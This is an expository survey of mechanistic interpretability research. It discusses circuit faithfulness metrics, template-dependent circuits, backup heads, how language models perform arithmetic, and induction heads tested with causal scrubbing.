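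A small random sample of prompts is enough to bound most bad cases. The worst of 59 randomly drawn prompts is at least as bad as the 95th percentile with probability 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. Rarer failures require more prompts. According to one paper, a tight bound on the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence needs 31,236. Any such bound applies only to the kind of prompt sampled, not to a new template.

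Wu and colleagues give a less worrying explanation for extreme per-prompt scores. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the model's effect, which is sometimes close to zero. If the model favors the right name by 0.02 and the circuit favors it by 0.42, faithfulness is 21, though the two differ by only 0.4. If the model favors it by 3 and the circuit by 2, faithfulness is a respectable 0.67, though the gap is larger, at 1.

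This pattern appeared in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks. The most extreme ratios came from prompts where the model's effect was small, while the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to grow with the effect. Searching for a circuit separately on each prompt didn't help. For one subject-verb prompt, the distance from a perfect score was 0.267 with a 31-edge circuit and about 80 with a larger one.

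Another reason weak effects produce bad ratios is that the minor edges the search leaves out account for a larger share of the total. When the model's effect is large, the most important edges contribute much more, while the contributions of minor edges barely change.

This reply applies better to Miller and colleagues' results than to the adversarial study, which uses KL divergence, a measure with no denominator. Even a ratio inflated by a small denominator can reflect a real error. When the model barely prefers one answer, a gap of 0.4 between circuit and model can be enough for the circuit to predict the wrong one. Reporting the absolute gap next to the ratio and reading the worst prompts helps distinguish these errors from large ratios that are harmless.

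### Several circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues' two indirect-object circuits with 4.1% edge overlap came from a search that penalized shared edges, so they don't show whether ordinary searches would differ as much. Chen and colleagues also ran 20 searches without the penalty, changing only the random starting point, and still found different circuits. These circuits averaged 987 edges and got 99.95% of prompts right. Of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 20 appeared in all of them, and the average edge appeared in about three.

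The criterion for success was lenient, since a circuit only had to rank the right name above the wrong one with every edge outside the circuit set to zero. Chen and colleagues also tested two targets using Edge Pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep. When the circuit only had to get the task right, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.064. When it had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 0.340. Much of the variety thus comes from the lenient target, though the circuits still differ under the stricter one.

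The most striking example is a circuit with three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. With everything else set to zero, this circuit picks the right name 86.7% of the time, even though head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to.

One plausible reason is that no edge in the three-edge circuit controls where the head attends, so the head spreads its attention evenly. It then suppresses a name that appears twice more strongly than a name that appears once, and the circuit picks "Mary" by counting mentions. On TripleIO prompts, where Mary appears three times and John twice, such a circuit should pick John, though this is an inference from the head's usual role. GPT-2 small still leans toward Mary on these prompts. If the inference is right, new prompts can distinguish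 circuits that perform equally well on the old ones.

Because more than one circuit can explain the same behavior, the case for testing on new templates is stronger. Running several candidate circuits on both the old and new prompts is more informative than comparing their lists of edges.

### Parts that act only after a failure

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small do little until the main name movers are gone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much this distorts ablation results. When they removed the three main heads, the average logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each separately.

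Gong and colleagues prove that measuring single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

Their check measures each head twice:

score(head) = (effect of removing it after the main heads are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

A dormant backup scores high because its effect grows, while an irrelevant head scores near zero in both conditions. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, was 0.941 for this method and 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered this method's AUC to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing.

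To confirm that the eight top-ranked heads do the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and froze these eight at their normal outputs so that they couldn't compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when random heads were frozen instead. Adding the eight heads to a circuit that lacked backups also brought its response to losing the main heads closer to the full model's, reducing the mismatch from 0.47 to 0.24.

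That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A control method that picked heads with large effects after the removal reached 0.18, although removing the heads it picked was much less like removing the known backups. The evidence is also weaker beyond the indirect-object circuit. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of mechanism, the scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

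When a researcher tests a circuit on new prompts by ablating only the circuit, backup components outside it can compensate, which makes the circuit look less necessary than it is. Ablating everything outside the circuit avoids this problem because it removes those backups. Yao and colleagues ablated only their subject-verb circuit, so some of the preference that survived may come from components that contribute little when the circuit is intact.

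### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it. A circuit may then score well because it tolerates the replaced signals, even if another circuit reproduces the model's answers better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how often this happens.

They compared pairs of circuits with the same number of edges. They measured faithfulness as the KL divergence between the circuit's and the model's outputs on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model or, for the greater-than task, a correct answer. They called a pair misranked when the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second test. Both tests ablated everything outside the circuit, and the second always used swapped activations to do so.

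On four tasks in pretrained language models, including the indirect-object task, faithfulness misranked these shares of the pairs that each search method produced:

| Search method | Swapped activations | Average activations | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge subnetwork probing (learns which edges to keep) | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

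Most of the losses were small. With swapped activations, the preferred circuit in a misranked pair agreed with the model less often than the other circuit did, by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. Differences that small could easily reverse with another set of test prompts. Some reversals also come from comparing two kinds of score, since a small shift in probabilities can flip an answer when the top answers are nearly equally likely.

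Geng and colleagues made controlled edits to the published greater-than circuit. Faithfulness measured with zero ablation misranked 53.4% of the pairs of edited circuits, and in those pairs, the circuit it ranked higher did worse by 25.5 points on average.

They tested the explanation on 100 misranked pairs, chosen because the error persisted on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored the original signals on some of the ablated connections and checked whether the better circuit now scored higher on faithfulness. It did for 96 pairs, on both sets of prompts. For 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

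Replaced signals therefore contributed to these errors, but 96% overstates how well the repair would work in general, because the researchers tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair. All the pairs also began with the wrong ranking, so the result doesn't show how often restoring signals would make a right ranking wrong.

Geng and colleagues took all their prompts from the same tasks as the discovery prompts. Their results mean that, in a transfer test, a small drop in faithfulness on new prompts is weak evidence, and the circuit that scored best on the old prompts may not be the best one to carry over. Counting how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model is an easy second check. The published docstring circuit, for example, agreed with the model only 34% of the time in this test, compared with 99% for the indirect-object circuit.

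### Which template effects remain

The split by name order in indirect-object prompts is the best-supported case. Franco and colleagues found it by tracing single runs of the intact model, so replaced signals and averaging over prompts can't have produced it. Ge and colleagues used another method and saw different features in the two orders. Chen and colleagues added independent support by banning the three-edge circuit's connections. Searches over both orders together then found no circuit above 80% accuracy, but separate searches on each order still found sparse circuits that worked.

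Wu and colleagues' two groups of subject-verb templates also pass some of the checks. Noise from sampling or scoring would reduce edge overlap within each group as well as between them, but only the overlap between groups was close to zero. CEAP has no random starting point that could explain the difference. The evidence is limited to overlap, so it is still unclear whether the two sets of edges do different jobs.

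The finding seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrased prompts, though Wu and colleagues cite that work as evidence that paraphrasing changes circuits dramatically. One possible reason for the conflict is that Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt, while Méloux and colleagues searched over whole datasets, which can merge several mechanisms into one circuit that looks stable.

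The large transfer failures that Rai and colleagues report hold up. Their noise floor accounts for variation in the test prompts they drew but not in the discovery prompts, so a shortfall just above the floor could come from the circuit search. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first-box circuit fell short by 0.66 on prompts about the eighth box, which no known source of noise is likely to explain. The evidence for separate name and letter circuits in GPT-2 small is weaker, because the gap was 0.27 in one direction but only 0.13 in the other.

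Yao and colleagues' adverb result avoids most of these problems because they didn't search again. They tested the same neurons and head in the same way throughout, and the effect roughly halved when they added a word such as "often". A drop of that size is hard to attribute to the method, although we can't tell from it which other parts of Pythia-1B carry the number signal when an adverb comes before the verb.

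## Arithmetic: one algorithm or many narrow rules

In arithmetic, "beyond the tested prompts" is easy to define. If a researcher has explained how a model adds numbers up to 300, they can ask whether the explanation also covers 640 + 215, or the sum of two twenty-digit numbers. The answer depends on the procedure the model follows.

In this debate, an algorithm is a fixed sequence of steps that works the same way on every input, such as column addition. A bag of heuristics is a large set of narrow rules, each covering some inputs, whose combined effects produce the answer without one general procedure. One rule might raise the score of every number between 150 and 180, and another might raise the score of every number that ends in 8.

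A model that follows column addition should handle 6,412 + 2,973 as well as 12 + 73, provided it can read the digits and keep track of the columns. A model that relies on narrow rules should do well only on sums its rules cover. For example, a rule for answers between 150 and 180 wouldn't help it with 6,412 + 2,973, which is 9,385.

As with the adder and the table in the earlier thought experiment, results inside the tested range can't show whether a model uses one algorithm or many narrow rules. A large enough set of rules can pick out the right answer for all 90,601 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 300. Faithfulness doesn't help much either, because a faithful circuit could contain either. Most studies also keep only the prompts that the model gets right, which removes the mistakes that might distinguish the two.

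### The neurons that produce the answer

The main evidence for narrow rules comes from Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied four open models, chiefly Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Each prompt had four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =", and used one of the four basic operators. Operands ranged from 0 to 300, and answers had to be whole numbers that Llama3-8B represents as a single token, which it does up to about 1,000. The team used 100 correctly answered prompts per operator to find the circuit and another 100 to test it.

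To find the circuit, they replaced the activations of one attention head or MLP at a time with those from a random prompt with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =". Few heads had much effect on the answer. Three of those that did were used for all four operators, and each copied the first number, the operator or the second number to the final position. MLPs in the middle and late layers then did most of the remaining computation there. A simple trained classifier could read the answer from the model's vectors only at the final position, from layer 16 onward.

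The circuits' faithfulness averaged 0.96 and was lowest for multiplication, at 0.90, even though that circuit had 20 heads and the others had six each. Faithfulness is computed from the right answer's logit divided by the largest logit, which is more forgiving than a logit difference. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has a logit of 20, the ratio is 0.95 although the output is wrong. If the ratio is 0.5 when everything is ablated, faithfulness is (0.95 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.9. A score of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96% of the answers right.

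Nikankin and colleagues then patched individual neurons. For each operator, keeping only the 200 most important neurons in each middle and late layer, 3,200 neurons or about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness.

They treat each operator as a separate circuit because, they say, roughly 45% of the important neurons are unique to one operator. That figure looks too high. The appendix gives an average overlap (shared neurons divided by combined neurons) of 0.54 between the neuron sets of any two operators. At that overlap, two sets of 3,200 share about 2,240 neurons, or 70% of each set, so on average no more than about 30% of an operator's neurons can be unique to it. The 45% is probably the share of two operators' combined neurons that appear in only one of the sets.

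### Rules and votes

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of operands, and many plots showed a pattern that a person could name.

| Rule type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result falls in an interval | Result between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a given remainder | First number is even |
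| Digit pattern | The digits match a template | 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Identical operands | Both numbers are the same | Raises "0" in subtraction |
| Multiple results (division only) | The result is one of a few unrelated numbers | 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons raise the scores of the matching answers directly. Others respond to a single operand and pass information to later layers. To label a neuron, the team listed the prompts that a rule covers and an equal number of prompts to which the neuron responded most. For rules that raise answers directly, they also considered how much the neuron raised the score of the right answer. A neuron received a label if the two lists overlapped by at least 60%. By this test, 91% of the top neurons fit at least one rule.

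The labels are somewhat loose. A neuron can fit several of the many possible rules, and the modulo type alone provides 83 rules for each number it can apply to. Nikankin and colleagues set the 60% threshold by judging the false matches by hand, and they acknowledge that the rule types reflect patterns that people find easy to recognize.

The correct answer to "226 − 68 =" is 158. Nikankin and colleagues describe a neuron that is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Suppose that this neuron adds one point to every number in that range, and that another adds one point to every number ending in 8. Then 158, 168 and 178 are tied on two points. A modulo rule could break the tie, because 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, while 168 leaves 0 and 178 leaves 1. If a third neuron adds a point to numbers with a remainder of 2, then 158 has the highest score,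 although no single neuron has computed the subtraction.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by removing all the neurons that fit one rule. Accuracy on the prompts that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, more than it fell on other prompts. If the rules vote, removing one should lower accuracy only partly, because the other rules still favor the right answer. Some neurons also don't respond to all the prompts that fit their labels.

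The other ablation worked prompt by prompt. The team used the operands and the correct answer to predict which rules should apply, then removed the neurons that best fit those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. This is good evidence that the labels capture something about what the neurons do, but the sums came from the same range of operands that the team used to label the neurons.

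### Why some answers are wrong

Within that range, Llama3-8B correctly answered 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for the errors. Too few rules might apply to a prompt, or those that do might give the right answer too little support.

They compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the wrong prompts, so missing rules don't explain the errors. The total support for the correct answer was slightly lower on the wrong prompts, which suggests that the neurons' contributions were too weak. In the example above, if a modulo neuron added only 0.1 points to 158, that answer would be barely ahead of 168 and 178, and a little support for 168 from elsewhere could make the model choose 168 instead.

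This evidence is weak. The difference is small, and the analysis adds up support for the right answer but not for its rivals, even though a wrong answer wins only if it gets more support than the right one. The result also means that a list of rules doesn't show where the model will fail, since someone who counted the rules covering each prompt would have expected the prompts the model got wrong to be the easier ones.

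### Numbers on circles

Earlier work found a general procedure in small models trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, for example, 55 + 71 = 126 wraps around to 13. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how such a model represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It argues that during training the model replaces many separate facts with a principle that also covers sums outside the training set. Researchers named this angle-adding method the Clock algorithm, and later found that some small models use a different one, which they named Pizza.

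In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small model on six-digit addition and worked out its algorithm, which resembles ordinary column addition. They then copied its weights into a larger model, which reused the addition circuit for subtraction after further training.

General language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, so they may not arrive at the same solutions. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in training and found that the narrow rules developed gradually, starting from the earliest version that could do arithmetic reasonably well. They saw no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism.

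Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that three general models nonetheless use a form of the Clock algorithm. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B and GPT-J, an older open model. In GPT-J, the vector for a number a is close to

vector(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. The first entry grows steadily with the number, and each T adds a circle that repeats every T numbers. Together, a circle and the steady rise form a helix. For example, 37 is at position 1 on the circle that repeats every 2 numbers, position 2 on the circle for 5, position 7 on the circle for 10 and position 37 on the circle for 100.

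Adding then means rotating around these circles. For 37 + 85, moving 5 steps from 7 on the circle of 10 ends at 2, and moving 85 steps from 37 on the circle of 100 ends at 22. Since 22 and 122 are at the same point on both circles, the model needs the steadily growing part to distinguish them. Trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b) would let a model rotate by multiplying values it already has.

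Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching it into runs on a different sum. At the best layer, patching in the real vector for the first number raised the right answer's logit by 8.34, compared with 7.21 for the fitted helix and 6.13 for a reconstruction from the nine directions in which the vectors varied most. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two numbers' helices to the final position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

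The rotation is the least certain part. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the one for a + b, and they suggest the Clock algorithm could be one of several methods a model combines. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. It also did worse than the nine-direction baseline on integer division and on multiplication by 1.5.

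The helix may not extend far beyond the numbers tested. GPT-J's vectors for whole numbers jump sharply at 100, which Kantamneni and Tegmark take to mean that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. So even if GPT-J adds numbers below 100 by rotation, it may not add 640 and 215 the same way.

GPT-J's accuracy on addition also differed considerably between the two studies. It got 23% of additions right when Nikankin and colleagues used bare prompts with operands up to 300, and 80.5% when Kantamneni and Tegmark added instructions to the prompt and used numbers below 100.

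### Exact digits and rough sizes

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, seems to add two-digit numbers differently. Researchers traced 36 + 59 through its features with a method that analyzes one prompt at a time, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "about 92". The other gets the final digit from what amounts to a memorized table, in which 6 and 9 give 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the right answer.

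This method combines an exact rule with an approximate one. The table of final digits works for numbers of any size, as column addition does, but the estimate must be close enough to choose between 85 and 95. An estimate of 88 would give 85. When asked how it got the answer, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which doesn't match the traced paths.

The feature for 6 + 9 also responds to text that doesn't look like a sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it is active where the model has to predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 will end at minute 45. It is also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicts the year 1995. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36. Replacing the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year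 from 1995 to 1998.

This is some of the best evidence that a part of an arithmetic circuit works outside the prompts that revealed it. But it covers only one step. Other parts of the model have to recognize that a citation calls for addition and supply the founding year, and explaining how they do so is left for future work. These cases were also found by looking at text that activates the feature, which shows how varied its uses are but not how often the model adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 without it.

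### Circles made of narrow rules

The narrow rules and the circles may be two descriptions of the same neurons. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents the twelve months on a circle, but it appears to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February instead of moving around the circle.

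To test this, they located the directions in the model's vector that hold the result and swapped their contents between prompts. Copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should produce "February". For months, weekdays and hours, these swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time, and for months they worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly. Copying from months into plain addition gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, such as 114 instead of 14.

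Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All of these periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. They suggest that the model never needs the hundreds place for months, weekdays or hours.

Most of the computation happened in layer 18, where 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, took part in all the tasks. These neurons formed separate groups, each handling one period. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account by Goodfire, the interpretability company involved in the study, uses 6 + 8 as an example. On the circle of 2, 0 + 0 gives 0. On the circle of 5, 1 + 3 gives 4, and on the circle of 10, 6 + 8 wraps around to 4. Together these positions describe 14.

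A neuron that is active when a sum ends in 4 implements a narrow rule in Nikankin and colleagues' sense. A set of such neurons covering all ten last digits forms a circle. The two accounts would then differ mainly in whether they describe each neuron or the group.

Circular features don't account for every rule. The subtraction neuron that Nikankin and colleagues describe responds only to results from 150 to 180, but a neuron that tracked results modulo 100 should also respond to results from 50 to 80. Nikankin and colleagues regard circular features as only part of the mechanism.

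The causal evidence for the circles is also limited, because Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to change an answer by moving the model's position on them. This suggests that other parts of the model also affect the answer. Goodfire calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete".

### The same sum in words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether models also use the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues described when the same problem is written as Python code or a short story. They ranked the late-layer neurons separately for each format in three Llama 3 models and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats. Overlap was greatest for the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as they included less important ones, so the formats seem to share a core of important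 neurons.

The format still affects accuracy. On the same 2,520 multiplication problems, Llama-3-8B got 75.4% right when they were written as plain arithmetic, 96.9% as code and 65.3% as word problems.

Naganna and colleagues looked at problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the plain arithmetic errors in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model fails because the shared circuit is in the wrong state, not because it uses a different circuit.

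The repair doesn't establish that. The neurons come from layer 16 onward at the final position, where the model is forming its answer. Copying them from a correct run probably copies much of the answer too, which would fix an error whatever caused it. If the model had used a different circuit for plain arithmetic, or misread one of the numbers, the copied neurons could still have supplied the right result.

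The shared neurons also don't behave identically in each format. Naganna and colleagues used Nikankin and colleagues' method to label them by rule type, and only 30.6% received exactly the same set of labels in all three formats. This share was 53.9% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the other operators. Neurons can have several labels, and the average overlap between the labels in two formats was 0.75, so many of the differences are partial.

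The experiments left the attention heads and early layers untouched. Naganna and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mamidanna and colleagues, which found that the attention paths that bring the numbers to the final position in plain arithmetic aren't enough for word problems and code. Whether an arithmetic circuit passes a transfer test could therefore depend on whether it includes those paths. The late neurons that compute the answer seem more general than the parts that find the numbers.

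### Longer numbers

Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not apply to models that read numbers one digit at a time, because the methods people use for arithmetic depend on separating the digits. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) found some digit-by-digit structure both in models that read numbers this way and in models that don't. Separate groups of MLP neurons handled the units, tens and hundreds, and intervening on one group changed the model's answer at that digit. This resembles column addition without the carrying. If the groups work independently, some other mechanism has to carry into the tens when the units add up to ten or more.

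Carrying is also where errors cluster. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studied sums of several numbers and found that a model's internal states group by the digit it is about to write and, within each group, by the carry from the column to the right. Errors were common when a state fell between the groups for different digits. This finding comes from a two-dimensional picture of the states, so it is weaker evidence than an intervention would provide.

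*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on much longer sums. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four other systems added two numbers of the same length, from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 sums at each length. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

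Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9% of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For 555555 + 123456, a shift of one place gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. In a close-carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In 145 + 351 = 496, the tens column adds up to 9, and a model that wrongly carries from it would begin its answer with 5.

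How a model splits numbers into tokens affected misalignment. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, leaving any remaining one or two digits in a shorter token at the end. The model's accuracy was noticeably higher when the length was a multiple of three, so a 60-digit sum could be easier than a 58-digit one.

Errors at close carries looked roughly independent. If a model makes a mistake at each close carry with probability p, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.02, it would get about 92% of sums with 4 close carries right, and about 74% of sums with 15. Around a fifth of columns are close carries, so these sums would have numbers of about 20 and 75 digits. The formula matched the position of the first carrying error fairly well, though several models were less likely to make a mistake at the last close carry.

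This pattern looks more like a general procedure that the model carries out unreliably than a perfect algorithm or a set of rules tied to particular ranges of values. A perfect algorithm would make no errors, and rules tied to ranges wouldn't fail specifically at column sums of 9 and 10. But Bie and colleagues examined only the answers, so they can't show what procedure the models used. Their models also write an answer over many tokens, while the other studies explain how a model produces one token, so an explanation of how Llama3-8B computes 226 − 68 is little evidence of how GPT-5 keeps 58 columns aligned.

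### Whether enough rules make an algorithm

One might object that an algorithm and a bag of heuristics differ only in degree. Even the column adder in the thought experiment could look up its one-digit sums in a table, and a pocket calculator is built from simple switches that each follow a narrow rule. If a bag of heuristics gives the right answer to every sum, refusing to call it an algorithm may seem arbitrary.

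Narrow parts don't rule out an algorithm, as the objection says. It matters more how many rules the model needs as numbers get larger, and whether the rules connect in a way that carries over to new inputs. Covering every result below 1,000 with ranges of 30 takes 34 rules, and covering every result below one million takes 33,334. The adder's table of one-digit sums needs no new entries for larger numbers. A model could use both kinds of rule, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to.

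The circles are an intermediate case. They extend to larger numbers without new rules, since 640 and 215 have the same positions on the circle of 10 as 40 and 15. But the periods found so far give only the last two digits of the answer, so the model must get the rest some other way.

This could be tested with single-token numbers, because Nikankin and colleagues labeled neurons using operands up to 300 and Llama3-8B also has single tokens for larger numbers. If a neuron labeled "result ends in 8" is active for 427 + 231 = 658 and raises the same answers as before, its rule about final digits holds beyond the range used to label it. A neuron labeled "result between 150 and 180" should be inactive for this sum, and some other neuron would have to supply the approximate size. Until someone checks, each label describes what a neuron does on the sums used to assign it, and a researcher can't tell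 from the labels alone which neurons Llama3-8B would use for 640 + 215.

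## Induction heads: from repeated random tokens to natural text

Researchers label induction heads, like arithmetic neurons, on a narrow set of inputs. Each input is a string of random tokens followed by the same string. If token A came just before token B earlier in the text, an induction head raises the score of B when A appears again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that this rule works whatever A and B are. Induction heads are therefore a good test of whether an explanation found on artificial prompts holds on ordinary text.

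### How two heads complete a pattern

Suppose a story has mentioned the Dursleys, whose surname splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and the model has just read "Mrs. D" followed by "urs". The next token should be "ley".

The explanation involves two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token forward, so the vector at the first "ley" also encodes that "urs" came before it. At the second "urs", the induction head's query matches the key at the first "ley", so the head attends to that "ley" and raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

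One head can't do this alone, because a head computes its attention from the vectors at two positions, and the vector at "ley" contains nothing about the preceding token until a head in an earlier layer has copied that information there. This is why one-layer models don't form induction heads.

GPT-2 seems to have a second mechanism for induction. Olsson and colleagues found evidence that an earlier head attends from the second "urs" to the first and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position one step forward and attends there. Both mechanisms produce the same copying, so behavioral tests can't distinguish them.

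### How a head earns the label

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on repeated random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the score of whatever token it attends to (copying). They use random tokens because, in ordinary text, a head could do well by attending to words that are generally likely to come next.

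*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) computes a head's prefix-matching score from 50 random tokens, r_1 to r_50, followed by the same tokens again. If r'_i is the second copy of token i, the score is the head's average attention from r'_i to r_(i+1). A head that always puts all its attention on r_(i+1) scores 1.

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more on a similar test, and some scored as high as 0.98. They didn't measure copying, and they note that a high score is only a proxy for the mechanism.

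The list of induction heads depends on the kind of input. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) describes the same test on SpiritLM, a model that handles both speech and text. Of the 50 heads with the highest scores on speech, 25 were not among the top 50 on text. Ablating only those 25 hurt the model's ability to learn a speech task from examples about as much as ablating all 50, while ablating the 25 heads specific to text hurt it less.

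### The claim about in-context learning

Language models usually predict tokens late in a text better than tokens near the start, because they have more context. Olsson and colleagues call this in-context learning. They measure it by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token than on the 50th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. They hypothesize that induction heads produce most in-context learning in models of every size.

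"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same period, in-context learning, measured as the drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th, rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A drop of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th, on a geometric average, since e^0.4 is about 1.5.

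They offer six kinds of evidence, which cover different models:

| Finding | Kind of evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training | Correlational | All sizes |
| A design change that makes induction heads easier to form also brings in-context learning to one-layer models | Interventional | One and two layers |
| Ablating induction heads greatly reduces in-context learning | Causal | One to six layers |
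| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Examples | Up to 13 billion parameters |
| The weights show how the heads work | Mechanistic | Mainly small models without MLPs |
| Measurements look alike in small and large models | Analogy | Large models |

The strongest evidence comes from ablations, which cover only the small models. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues call the evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning only suggestive. For large models, they rely mainly on correlation. As an alternative explanation, they suggest that other heads that combine information across layers might form in the same period and together contribute more than induction heads do.

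The study comes closest to showing varied uses of these heads in its examples from the 13-billion-parameter model. One head that passes the random-token test also attends to the matching word when the model translates between English, French and German. Given lines such as "April fish", each followed by a number for its category, another head attends to earlier lines of the same category, with about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. These examples show that a head can do more than literal copying, but not how often such heads matter in ordinary use.

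### The simple explanation on web text

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested the two-head explanation on ordinary web text with a method it introduced in *Causal Scrubbing*. An explanation implies that some activations don't matter, so the experimenter replaces those with activations from another text and checks whether the model still performs as well.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports the experiment on a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, the kind of model for which Olsson and colleagues have their strongest evidence. The researchers scored only predictions that followed tokens chosen because copying earlier patterns tends to help after them. The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the researchers replaced the outputs of the model's two induction heads with outputs from another text. An explanation recovers 0%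 if the loss stays at 0.213 and 100% if it returns to 0.160.

The simple explanation claims that an induction head's value (what the head copies) comes only from the token itself, its query only from the current token, and its key only from the previous-token head. Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90%, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%. Tested together, the three claims recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

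The researchers then allowed the heads to use more information:

| Explanation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Simple two-head explanation | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, but only through their typical attention to the current or previous token | 62% |
| Queries and keys draw on the last three tokens | 76% |
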